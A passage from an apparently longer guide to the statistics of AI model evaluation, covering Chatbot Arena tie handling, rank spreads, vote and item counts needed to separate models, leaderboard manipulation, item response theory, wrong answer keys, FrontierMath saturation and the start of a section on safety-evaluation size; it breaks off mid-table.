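*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena's published code counted each win or loss as two results and each tie as one win plus one loss, so a tie was worth half a win to each model. The announcement of Arena-Rank doesn't specify the current rule, but judging from the leaderboard's numbers, the same rule seems to apply, including to "both are bad" votes.

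Arena's default ranking must include both ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes, because the version of the leaderboard without ties leaves out more votes than ordinary ties alone could account for. It lists 133,332 votes for Claude 3 Opus instead of 194,909, a drop of 32%, and Llama 3 70B loses 34%. Most of these models' votes probably date from 2024, and in the public log up to August of that year, ordinary ties made up only 18.7% of votes, or 35.7% together with "both are bad". The ratings fit this too. Including ties shrinks the gap between the two models from 68 points to 45, about two-thirds of its size, and roughly two-thirds of their votes are decisive.

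Ties make up about 23% to 26% of the votes for the newest top models. Removing them widens those models' intervals by about a third, for example from ±6 to ±8 points. If Arena's formula treated ties, which count as half wins, like ordinary wins and losses, the increase would be only about 15%, so the intervals apparently allow for the smaller variation in tied votes. Removing ties also widens the gaps between models, and the models' possible ranks barely change.

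### What a rank spread means

Each model has a raw rank, which is simply its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank its confidence interval allows. Arena calculates the spread as follows:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above this model's lower limit.

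The table shows the top eight models on Arena's leaderboard shortly before Gemini 4 Neon was added. The models' names were inferred from their prices and scores.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
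| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536. No model's interval lies entirely above it, so its best rank is 1. Two other models have upper limits above 1,516 (Gemini 4 Argon at 1,527 and Muse Wonder at 1,517), so its worst rank is 3.

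By 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon had grown from 4 points to 7, and Gemini 4 Neon had entered in third place with 1,512.

### Overlapping intervals and direct tests

Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ significantly. Suppose two independent ratings have the same standard error, s, and their 95% intervals just touch. The ratings are then 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so

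z = 3.92 / √2 = 2.77

The p-value is about 0.006, so requiring the intervals not to overlap is much stricter than using the usual 0.05 threshold. If one interval is far wider than the other, the required z falls towards 1.96.

Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder are close to the equal case. Their rounded intervals meet at 1,517, and Muse Wonder's rank spread includes first place. Yet the 11-point difference gives a z of about 2.8. Of the 19 pairs of neighbours in the top 20, only this one differs significantly at the 0.05 level. These tests treat the ratings as independent, which is only approximately true because the models faced many of the same opponents. An exact test also needs the covariance between the two ratings, which the leaderboard doesn't show.

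Comparing rank spreads can be even more misleading. Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, as those of Gemini 4 Argon (1–3) and Claude Opus 4.7 (3–14) do. Yet these two models are 21 points apart, which is about six standard errors, and their confidence intervals are well separated. The spreads overlap only because either model could rank third under some combination of scores. To compare two particular models, we should use their scores and confidence intervals.

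### Votes needed for one pair

If only votes between the two models count, the number of decisive votes needed for 90% power is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) = 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the stronger model's win share minus one half. A true win share of 56% gives δ = 0.06 and requires about 730 decisive votes. This is the earlier formula for discordant items with 1.28 in place of 0.84, since the target is now 90% power instead of 80%.

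To work out how many votes separate neighbours on the leaderboard, we have to convert rating gaps into win shares. A 20-point lead means an expected score of 52.9%, counting ties as half wins. If 25% of votes are ties, the higher-rated model is expected to win 53.8% of the decisive votes.

| Lead in points | Win share among decisive votes | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed, with 25% ties |
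|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 44,600 | 59,500 |
| 7 | 51.3% | 14,600 | 19,400 |
| 10 | 51.9% | 7,100 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 53.8% | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| 40 | 57.6% | 450 | 600 |

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each pair of models on Arena typically has only tens to hundreds of votes. Direct votes alone could therefore establish few of the differences among the leading models.

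### Votes against other models

Most of the evidence about a pair of models comes from their results against other opponents. Suppose A and C each have n decisive votes against B, and all three are close in strength. On the log-odds scale, the estimated gap between each model and B has a variance of about 4/n, so the estimated gap between A and C has a variance of about 8/n. Direct votes between A and C would give the same variance with only n/2 votes, so each of the 2n indirect votes is worth about a quarter of a direct vote.

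Indirect votes can still supply most of the information about a pair of models because there are so many of them. If 100 evenly matched models each have 100 votes against every other model, any two have only 100 direct votes between them, but all the votes together estimate the gap between the two as precisely as 5,000 direct votes would. This equivalent number of direct votes is the pair's effective sample size.

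A vote between unequal models gives less information than a vote between evenly matched ones. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) measures the information in a vote as p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one model beats the other. An even match gives 0.25, while a match that one side wins 90% of the time gives 0.09.

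On the leaderboard above, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a combined total of about 25,000 votes. Judging by their intervals, the effective sample size for the gap between them is only about 2,800 direct votes, mainly because Gemini 4 Carbon has few votes. Detecting a true lead of four points would require about 59,500 direct votes. With votes against the field instead, each model would need about 119,000 even in the ideal case, and only six of the 315 highest-ranked models have that many.

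Comparing two models through their results against shared opponents is only as reliable as the assumption that one number describes each model's strength. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B more often than such results implied. More votes against other models would make the prediction more precise but would not correct this error.

### Lee's analysis of past votes

Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (January 2026) examined how often two models have enough votes between them to detect a difference. Of 34 Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had win shares within 10 percentage points of 50%. The median distance from 50% among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 decisive votes to detect. On a coding arena, 27 of 66 pairs were within 10 points, but some had as few as ten decisive votes, so their win shares are very uncertain.

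The 17.6% figure is far too low for today's leading models. With 25% ties, a 60% win share corresponds to a lead of about 53 points. The top 40 models on the leaderboard are all within 51 points of each other, so every pair among them belongs in Lee's difficult group.

Lee suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate how many a full study would need. In the paper's example, a 56% win share in 50 votes gives an estimate of about 730 votes, but the 95% interval for that share is about 42% to 70%. About 66 votes would be enough if the true share were 70%, while no number would be enough if it were 50%. As with a benchmark, it is safer to plan for the smallest lead that would matter.

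#### The effect of the tie rule

Lee also calculated the requirement for a relatively close pair, at the tenth percentile of distance from 50%, under three rules for ties:

| Rule | Distance from 50% | Lee's requirement | Requirement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 13.3 points | 186 | 149 |
| Half a win each | 10.5 points | 300 | 239 |
| Count every tie against the first-listed model | 9.3 points | 385 | 304 |

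Lee's numbers are about 25% higher than the paper's own formula gives, for no stated reason. More importantly, the calculation that counts ties as half wins assumes that every vote is a win or a loss. If the first two rows describe the same pair, about 21% of its votes are ties. Ties add less variance than wins or losses, and allowing for this reduces the requirement from 239 votes to about 189, of which 149 are decisive. So counting ties as half wins doesn't require any more decisive votes than dropping them. The third rule biases the comparison by giving ties to one model regardless of its quality.

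#### Choosing prompts and counting repeat voters

Testing every type of prompt first and then concentrating on those that best separate two models saves an arena votes only if a few types contain most of the difference between the models. Lee proves that if the differences are spread evenly over prompt types, no plan that concentrates on certain types can do much better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is.

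In a test on past Chatbot Arena votes, this two-stage plan did not increase average power and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark with fixed prompts, average power across 15 pairs rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. The Chatbot Arena test grouped prompts into coarse types, such as language, so it could have missed a more useful grouping. The proof concerns detecting a difference on any type of prompt. If A is better at coding and B at poetry, both differences count, even if they cancel out in the overall win share. Concentrating votes on coding would then make A look better overall than it is.

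Lee reports that correlation between votes on the same prompt has almost no effect on the standard errors, but over 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so very few votes could be correlated in this way. Votes by the same person are a more likely source of dependence. According to LMArena, visitors can also continue a conversation after voting, and Arena then passes the winning answer to the next two models as context. Consecutive votes can therefore share a topic, a voter and part of the text.

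### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first in a Chatbot Arena dataset. Huang and colleagues found these votes by estimating how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential ones and refitted the ratings to confirm the change. Neither vote compared the two leading models directly, so removing them changed the ranking only indirectly.

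This mainly shows that the top two models were almost exactly level. Removing a small share of votes can erase even a statistically significant lead. If A beats B by 5,098 votes to 4,902, the p-value is 0.05, but removing 196 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, erases the lead. For the same p-value, this share shrinks as votes accumulate, falling to 0.2% with a million votes.

The method is mainly useful for identifying the votes that most affect the ranking, which the confidence intervals can't do, so that people can check those votes for mistakes or abuse. Huang and colleagues also found that the MT-Bench ranking was more robust, and suggested that this was due to its expert judges and carefully designed prompts. A wider gap between its leading models could also make the ranking more robust.

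Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they could change the top model by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Their search can miss smaller sets, so fewer changes might be enough. Removing 24 of 109,892 basketball results also changed the top team, so the problem isn't specific to chatbots.

They also took one pair of neighbours in each dataset's ranking and looked for changes that would put the lower one's confidence interval entirely above the other's. This required about 13 times as many altered results, on average, as reversing the pair's order. Even 30 random changes hardly affected the overall ranking. Losing a few votes by accident is therefore unlikely to matter much, but deliberate manipulation could.

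An outsider can cast new votes but can't delete other people's, so the number of added votes needed to swap two models is the most relevant to manipulation. That number should be compared with the votes involving those models, not with the whole dataset. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, about 50 extra losses would have erased Gemini 4 Carbon's four-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon. Those losses equal 1.2% of the votes involving Gemini 4 Carbon, but less than 0.001% of all votes on the leaderboard.

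### Gaining rank by entering more models

A developer who enters several nearly identical models can gain rank by luck, because each entry receives its own votes and its own random error. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. They prove that it can help a developer reach first place even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and they also find it in simulations based on Arena data.

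The gain depends on the ratings' standard errors. If each entry has an interval of ±5 points, the higher-scoring of two identical entries will be rated about 1.4 points above their true strength on average, and the highest-scoring of ten about 3.9 points above it. Near rank 30, that could mean a gain of about five places. The published interval for the top entry is also misleading, because the chance that it lies entirely above the true strength rises from 2.5% for a single entry to about 22% for the highest-scoring of ten.

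For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered identical copies of a model in the arena, and one finished several places above the other. Arena replied that identical models receive scores within a reasonable confidence interval. Both can be true, because the difference between two copies is ordinary sampling error, but reporting only the better score turns that error into an advantage. If a developer chooses among private test versions before release, new votes on the chosen model will gradually reduce the bias. Hays and colleagues study a different case, in which every version stays on the public leaderboard and the developer benefits from whichever ranks highest.

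Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models. If the votes put two models in the opposite order, both receive the lower of their two scores, so a lucky copy can't finish above a model that its developer ranked higher. They prove that the possible gain from extra entries then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. With only tens or hundreds of votes per pair, this guarantee may still allow a gain of a few places.

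## Which test items separate models, and should only those be kept?

An item separates two models best when each has about an even chance of getting it right and when success depends strongly on ability. A short test made of such items can rank models with a fraction of the usual number of items. It shouldn't replace the full benchmark, because its scores don't measure how often a model succeeds on ordinary questions. "Effective sample size" here means the number of these ideal items that would separate the models as well as a given test does.

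### Correlation with the rest of the test

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) defines the classical measure of item discrimination as the correlation between test-takers' results on one item and their scores on the whole test. It is better to leave the item out of the score, because otherwise part of the correlation is the item's correlation with itself.

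Suppose six models score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on the rest of a test. The table shows four possible items:

| Item | Models that get it right | Correlation, all six models | Correlation, top three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 80 and 90 | 0.88 | Undefined |
| 2 | 90 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 3 | All six | Undefined | Undefined |
| 4 | 40, 50 and 70 | −0.68 | −0.87 |

Item 1 has the highest correlation across all six models, but it is useless for comparing the top three, which all get it right. Item 2 has a lower overall correlation but is better for comparing those three. Item 3 has zero variance, so its correlation is undefined. Weaker models do better on item 4, which often means the answer key is wrong.

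### The two-parameter model

Item response theory replaces the correlation with a curve for each item. In the two-parameter version, a model of ability θ gets an item right with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and a is its discrimination. Analysts usually set the scale so that the sampled models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a is 1.5, a model whose ability is half a unit below the item's difficulty has a 32% chance of success, and a model half a unit above it has a 68% chance. If a is 0.3, those chances are 46% and 54%.

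How much does one answer tell us about θ? Write u = 1 for a right answer and u = 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the answer's probability is u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P). As θ rises, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), so this logarithm changes at the rate

a(u − P)

At the true ability, that rate averages zero, and its variance is a² times the variance of u:

information = a²P(1 − P)

If the variance is large, the probability of the observed answers falls quickly as θ moves away from its true value, so the answers estimate θ more precisely. The information from different items adds up if their results are independent for a model of given ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is then about one divided by the square root of the total information.

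For an item with a = 1.5 at exactly the model's level, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. Easier items give less:

| How far the item is below the model's ability | Chance of success | Information | Items needed to equal one at the model's level | Chance that two models of this ability disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 unit | 82% | 0.34 | 1.7 | 30% |
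| 2 units | 95% | 0.10 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 3 units | 98.9% | 0.024 | 23 | 2.2% |
| 4 units | 99.8% | 0.006 | 101 | 0.5% |

Items that are too hard give less information in the same way, and guessing reduces it further. If a model has a 25% chance of guessing the right option, an item matched to its ability gives 0.34 units of information instead of 0.56.

### The effective number of items

The last column of the table relates item information to discordant items. Two equally able models disagree on an item with probability 2P(1 − P), so the item's information is a²/2 times its expected discordance rate. A and B disagree on 48 of 1,000 items, so the total information is about 54 if every item has a discrimination of 1.5. Dividing by 0.56, the information from one ideal item, gives an effective sample size of about 96 ideal items. The two models would disagree on about half of those 96 items, which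 also gives about 48 discordant results.

Detecting A's lead requires 126 discordant items. We would expect to need about 2,610 ordinary items to get that many, but only about 250 ideal ones.

Discrimination matters even among items on which the models disagree. In the two-parameter model, the odds ratio between two models on an item is exp(a × gap), where a is the item's discrimination and the gap is the difference in the models' abilities. The ratio of 1.67 for A and B corresponds to a gap of 0.34 units if a is 1.5. On items with a = 0.5, the same gap would give A only 54% of the discordant items instead of 62.5%, and we would need about 1,090 discordant items instead of 126 to detect the difference. So an item can be non-discriminating because the models nearly always tie on it, or because each model is about equally likely to win when they don't tie.

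### Discrimination depends on the models tested

Säuberli and colleagues say one advantage of item response theory (IRT) is that an item's parameters don't depend on who took the test. This is true only if the IRT model's assumptions hold and the sample includes test-takers whose ability is near the item's difficulty. Either way, the information an item gives depends on the ability of the model we are testing, so a high discrimination parameter (*a*) doesn't guarantee that the item will be informative about that model.

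Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a version with four parameters per item to 12 models' answers on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong and four were deliberately weak. The benchmarks with the most discriminating items were nearly the least informative ones, and the reverse:

| Benchmark | Rank for discrimination (of 11) | Rank for information (of 11) |
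|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 11 |
| TheoremQA (university-level science) | 10 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 11 | 1 |

GSM8K's school mathematics problems sharply separate weak models from strong ones, but most strong models answer most of the problems correctly. The hardest items in the collection rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. With a discrimination of a = 1.5, it takes at least five or six items that far below a model's ability to provide as much information as one ideal item.

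Zhou and colleagues then built small tests from the collection and compared the resulting rankings with a reference ranking from two arenas. The table gives their results for 1,000 items, with the published variances converted to standard deviations:

| Items | Spread of scores, all models | Spread of scores, strong models | Rank correlation with arenas, strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 21 points | 3 points | 0.24 |
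| 1,000 at random | 20 points | 3 points | 0.24 |
| 1,000 most discriminating | 42 points | Under 1 point | 0.38 |
| 1,000 most informative | 6 points | 5 points | 0.90 |

Choosing by discrimination produced a test on which the strong models had practically identical scores. Choosing by information spread them out.

The correlation of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. The published values fit a ranking of seven strong models, which makes 21 pairs. That would mean the informative items put one pair in the wrong order, compared with eight for the whole collection. When weak models were included, using only the informative items raised the correlation from 0.64 to just 0.69, which is seven wrong pairs out of 45 instead of eight. If both comparisons used the same 1,000 items, six of those seven wrong pairs involved a weak model, while the whole collection made no mistakes on pairs involving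 a weak model.

The same models were also apparently used to choose the items and to test that choice. With 12 models, each item's four parameters are estimated from 12 right-or-wrong answers. Finally, the arenas measure human preference, so a set of items could match them better without measuring accuracy better.

### Items with zero discrimination

A much larger sample of models still leaves many items with no measurable discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from two public leaderboards. For most models, they used the probability assigned to the correct option instead of a right-or-wrong result, which holds more information. They fitted each of the 57 subjects separately. These are the three subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three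 with the lowest:

| Subject | Items | Items with zero discrimination | Median difficulty of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 5 | −0.94 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 97 | −0.93 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 62 | −0.90 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 58 | 1.19 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 46 | 2.11 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 121 | 2.33 |

Throwing out the 121 high school mathematics questions as bad items would be a mistake. Most of these entries are freely downloadable models, and the protocols did not let them work through a problem before answering. The difficulty of a typical mathematics question was more than two standard deviations above the average model's ability, so many results must have been close to guesses. Models that reason before answering could well get different scores on the same questions, or could all get them right.

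The zeros may also arise because the two-parameter model assumes that one ability explains all the results in a subject. The main underlying factor accounted for 64% of the variation between items in high school psychology, but only 21% in high school mathematics. An item that tests a separate skill, such as geometry, can look useless because it doesn't follow the general ranking. Removing it would make the test more consistent, but only because the test would cover fewer skills.

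The fitting method doesn't allow negative discrimination either, so some of the zeros may be items on which better models did worse.

### Negative discrimination and wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice questions about which answer is best. On 1,685 items (8%), every text-generating model gave the same answer, and that answer was usually right. They removed these items and a few with no clear majority answer. Of the 19,164 items that remained, about 15% had a correlation of 0.2 or less with the rest of the test.

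Their method fits each remaining item twice. In one fit, the chance of matching the answer key approaches 100% as ability rises, and in the other it approaches zero. The method flags an item if the second fit is better, which means the strongest models consistently give answers that differ from the key. Among the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were wrong or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

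The simple item-rest correlation did almost as well for the items it ranked lowest. Of the 100 items with the lowest correlations, 98% had wrong keys, though this fell to 88% for the lowest 200. A benchmark's maintainers could find many errors this way with a spreadsheet. Even the better method would miss some, since 3% of some 18,000 unflagged items, or roughly 550, would still have wrong keys.

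These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which keys were wrong after considering several strong models' judgments. The detector also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key, so neither it nor GPT-5.4 would catch a wrong key that all those models agree with.

Wrong answer keys matter most on a nearly solved test. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. On the 970 correctly keyed questions, model X misses two and model Y misses six others. On the 30 wrongly keyed questions, X always gives the true answer and gets no credit, while Y gives 25 true answers and five wrong ones that happen to match the key. Y therefore leads by 969 to 968, although it gave 11 wrong answers and X gave two. These 30 questions are 3% of the test but account for five of the 13 discordant items, and all five favour the worse model.

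A model can also match wrong answer keys because it has effectively learned them. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score answers) that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to one of them.

### A recently saturated benchmark

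FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. On the original version, GPT-5.4 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI now reports 98% for its newer model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

The two scores are not on the same scale because the test changed in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch reported faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes most of the flags as probably valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems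 and removed seven, leaving 43. So part of the earlier gap between the best models and a perfect score came from errors in the benchmark, and nobody could have told how much from the scores alone.

A score of 98% on 43 problems means one miss, so two models with that score can differ on at most two problems. The exact test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If another model missed the same problem as GPT-6 Astra, it would also have to miss six others for the difference to be significant, which would lower its score to 84%. Tier 4 therefore can't separate GPT-6 Astra from any model that scores above 84%, even though it separated weaker models well a few months earlier.

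The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. This differs slightly from the 98%, since one model may solve a problem that another misses.

Harder items don't automatically restore the separation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove them in a form that software can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four systems solved none, so every pair of systems tied on the other 66. Solving an open problem is remarkable, and a checked proof can't be a lucky guess, but the test still provides only two discordant items for comparing systems, as few as the nearly solved test.

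### The savings from a shorter test

Keeping only the items that separate models makes the most sense when we just want to know which model is better. Suppose that 90% of a large question bank is easy and 10% is hard, and that models A and B disagree on 2% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. The overall discordance rate is then 4.8%, as before. A random sample of 1,000 items would yield about 48 discordant ones, and so would 160 hard items. If A's share of the discordant items is the same in both groups, using only hard items gives the same evidence with about a sixth as many items.

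The savings can be larger for models that are still in training, because developers test them again and again. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested six models at between 61 and 94 points in their training, on six benchmarks. They used adaptive testing, which education has long used for people:

1. Estimate every item's difficulty and discrimination from other models' results.
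2. Give the new model a first item and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Choose the unused item that gives the most information at that ability.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

They compared this with randomly chosen items, scored either by accuracy or by estimated ability. Rank error is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that measures the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the training curve jumps from one point to the next. Lower values are better for both.

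| Items per benchmark | Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank error | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | Rank error | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | Rank error | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 10 | Fluctuation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Fluctuation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Fluctuation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the scoring, which gives more weight to discriminating items. Choosing items adaptively mainly reduced fluctuation. At 500 items, the adaptive test ranked models barely better than random items did, but its curve still fluctuated about half as much.

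Adaptive selection also avoided items with wrong answer keys, because such items usually have low discrimination. On MMLU, an adaptive 100-item session included 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Adaptive selection delayed saturation too. Late in one model's training, its accuracy on random HellaSwag items had levelled off, but its estimated ability kept rising.

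### Very small tests and close models

A tiny test can seem to rank a whole field of models well because most pairs are far apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models have to be before a small test ranks them correctly. They used the results of several hundred models on four benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they chose items using one group of models and tested those items on another group. They called a gap detectable if the small test put at least 80% of pairs with that gap in the same order as the full benchmark.

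Of the methods tested for choosing ten items, the best groups items with similar results across models and takes one from each group. It could reliably rank two models only if they were at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, another method based on item response theory needed a gap of 12.5 points, and random selection needed 20. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no ten-item test got the order right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

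Careful selection mattered less as the tests grew. At around 250 items (200 on GPQA), random selection was about as good as the other methods, and all of them could rank models that were 2 points apart. The method that worked best for ten items was the worst for 1,000. At that size, nearly half of its groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half of the benchmark, so one item in each large group had to represent many.

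The models people compare are often close in score. Among 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other, too close for any 25-item test to rank reliably. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points.

Getting the order right 80% of the time is also a much lower standard than statistical significance. For a random sample, it requires a true lead of 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.80 for 80% power at the 0.05 level. The stricter standard requires about 11 times as many items. A 250-item test that ranks two models correctly 80% of the time is useful for a quick check during development, but weak support for a published claim that one model is better.

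### What selection does to the score

A test that keeps only the items that separate models no longer estimates how often a model succeeds on the original questions. In the question bank above, A leads by 1.2 points overall and by 7.5 points on the hard items. Someone choosing a model for ordinary use would overestimate A's advantage sixfold by looking only at the hard items. Keeping only the 48 items on which A and B disagreed would change A's score from 88.0% to 62.5% and B's from 86.8% to 37.5%.

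Dropping the items that every model gets right also removes a way to detect that a new model has got worse at something easy. Safety questions made up a large share of the unanimous items that Land and Bikel removed, and a single new failure on a safety question can matter more than the ranking.

Items that separated last year's models may not separate this year's. An adaptive test handles this better than a fixed selection because it moves to harder items as models improve, but its difficulty estimates still come from earlier models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items no earlier model solved get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches these items, and the estimates don't distinguish the slightly harder ones from the almost impossible ones.

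The most serious mistake is to choose items using the results of the models being compared. With only A and B in the sample, an item has positive discrimination if A, the higher scorer, gets it right and B doesn't. The 18 items that only B got right have negative discrimination. If we removed them as faulty, A would win all 30 remaining discordant items, and the p-value would fall from about 0.1 to about two in a billion. The effect is weaker with more models in the sample, but each model's luck still influences which items stay.

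Random variation in the answers can also make items appear to separate models when they don't. Suppose two equally good models each have a 90% chance of success on every item. They will disagree on about 18% of the items. If we keep only those items and run both models again, they will disagree on about 18% of them, the same rate as on the full set.

### Safer ways to choose items

Calibrating items on other models removes the most direct form of this bias. Hofmann and colleagues estimated the item parameters from 102 models, leaving out the six they would test and their close relatives, such as smaller versions. Yauney and colleagues also separated the items, choosing from one half of a benchmark and checking the ranking on the other half. Results on the unseen half were almost as good when they chose items from a whole benchmark, and slightly worse when they chose within each subject.

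Good calibration needs many different models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in an item's parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't add to that number, and closely related models probably add less than independent ones. Calibration conditions should also match test conditions. Takayama and Shimizu found that the estimated abilities of the 22 models on both leaderboards shifted systematically between the two, largely because one leaderboard recorded probabilities and the other recorded right or wrong answers.

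Language models' predictions of which items will discriminate are not yet good enough to use, at least for tests taken by people. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 models to predict the discrimination of 793 reading questions. Within a given level of English, the typical correlation between predicted and actual discrimination was 0.01. Having the models answer the questions and calculating discrimination from their results raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still too low for choosing items.

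We can shorten the test without biasing the accuracy estimate by taking more of the informative items and then weighting the results. For a 250-item test drawn from the question bank above, the best plan for estimating A's overall lead takes about 75 hard items and 175 easy ones, then weights the easy group at 90% and the hard group at 10%, their shares of the bank. The standard error is about 1.15 points, compared with 1.39 for 250 random items, so the weighted test is as precise as about 360 random ones. The gain is modest because most of the bank is easy, and a small difference on the easy items also affects the total. Items have to be grouped using earlier models' results or the questions' content, not the answers of A and B.

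Results from an adaptive test should include the precision of the estimate. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the standard error of a model's ability fell below the average gap between neighbours on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. The rule is reasonable for following one model's progress, but not precise enough for comparing two finished models. If both standard errors are just below the threshold, two neighbours an average distance apart differ by only about 0.7 standard errors of the difference. Reaching 2.8 standard errors would take about 16 times as many equally informative items.

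On a nearly solved benchmark, checking the answer keys is often more useful than collecting more answers. Reviewers should check every discordant item without knowing which model won it, and apply the same corrections to every model. They should also check items that both models failed, since a corrected key could turn one into a win for either model. Maintainers who publish a short version should keep the full benchmark available and occasionally run new models on a random sample of it. This provides new data for recalibration and can reveal items that have started separating models again.

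## How large must a safety evaluation be?

The size depends on the claim. About 300 prompts with no failures are enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%. Showing that one model has half the harm rate of another takes between 1,560 and 4,670 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and about ten times as many if it is 0.1%.

Most prompts in a safety comparison end in ties because harmful behaviour is rare. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, their results can differ on at most 1.5%. Both models pass nearly all the rest, and those prompts provide no evidence about which model is safer. The effective sample size for ranking the two is the number of prompts on which their results differ, often only a handful in a test of several hundred.

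### The power of eight test suites

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur calculated the power of eight suites that developers cite as evidence of safety. The calculation assumes true harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The table shows the smallest suite, the largest and the two most widely cited:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect the halving |
|---|---|---|
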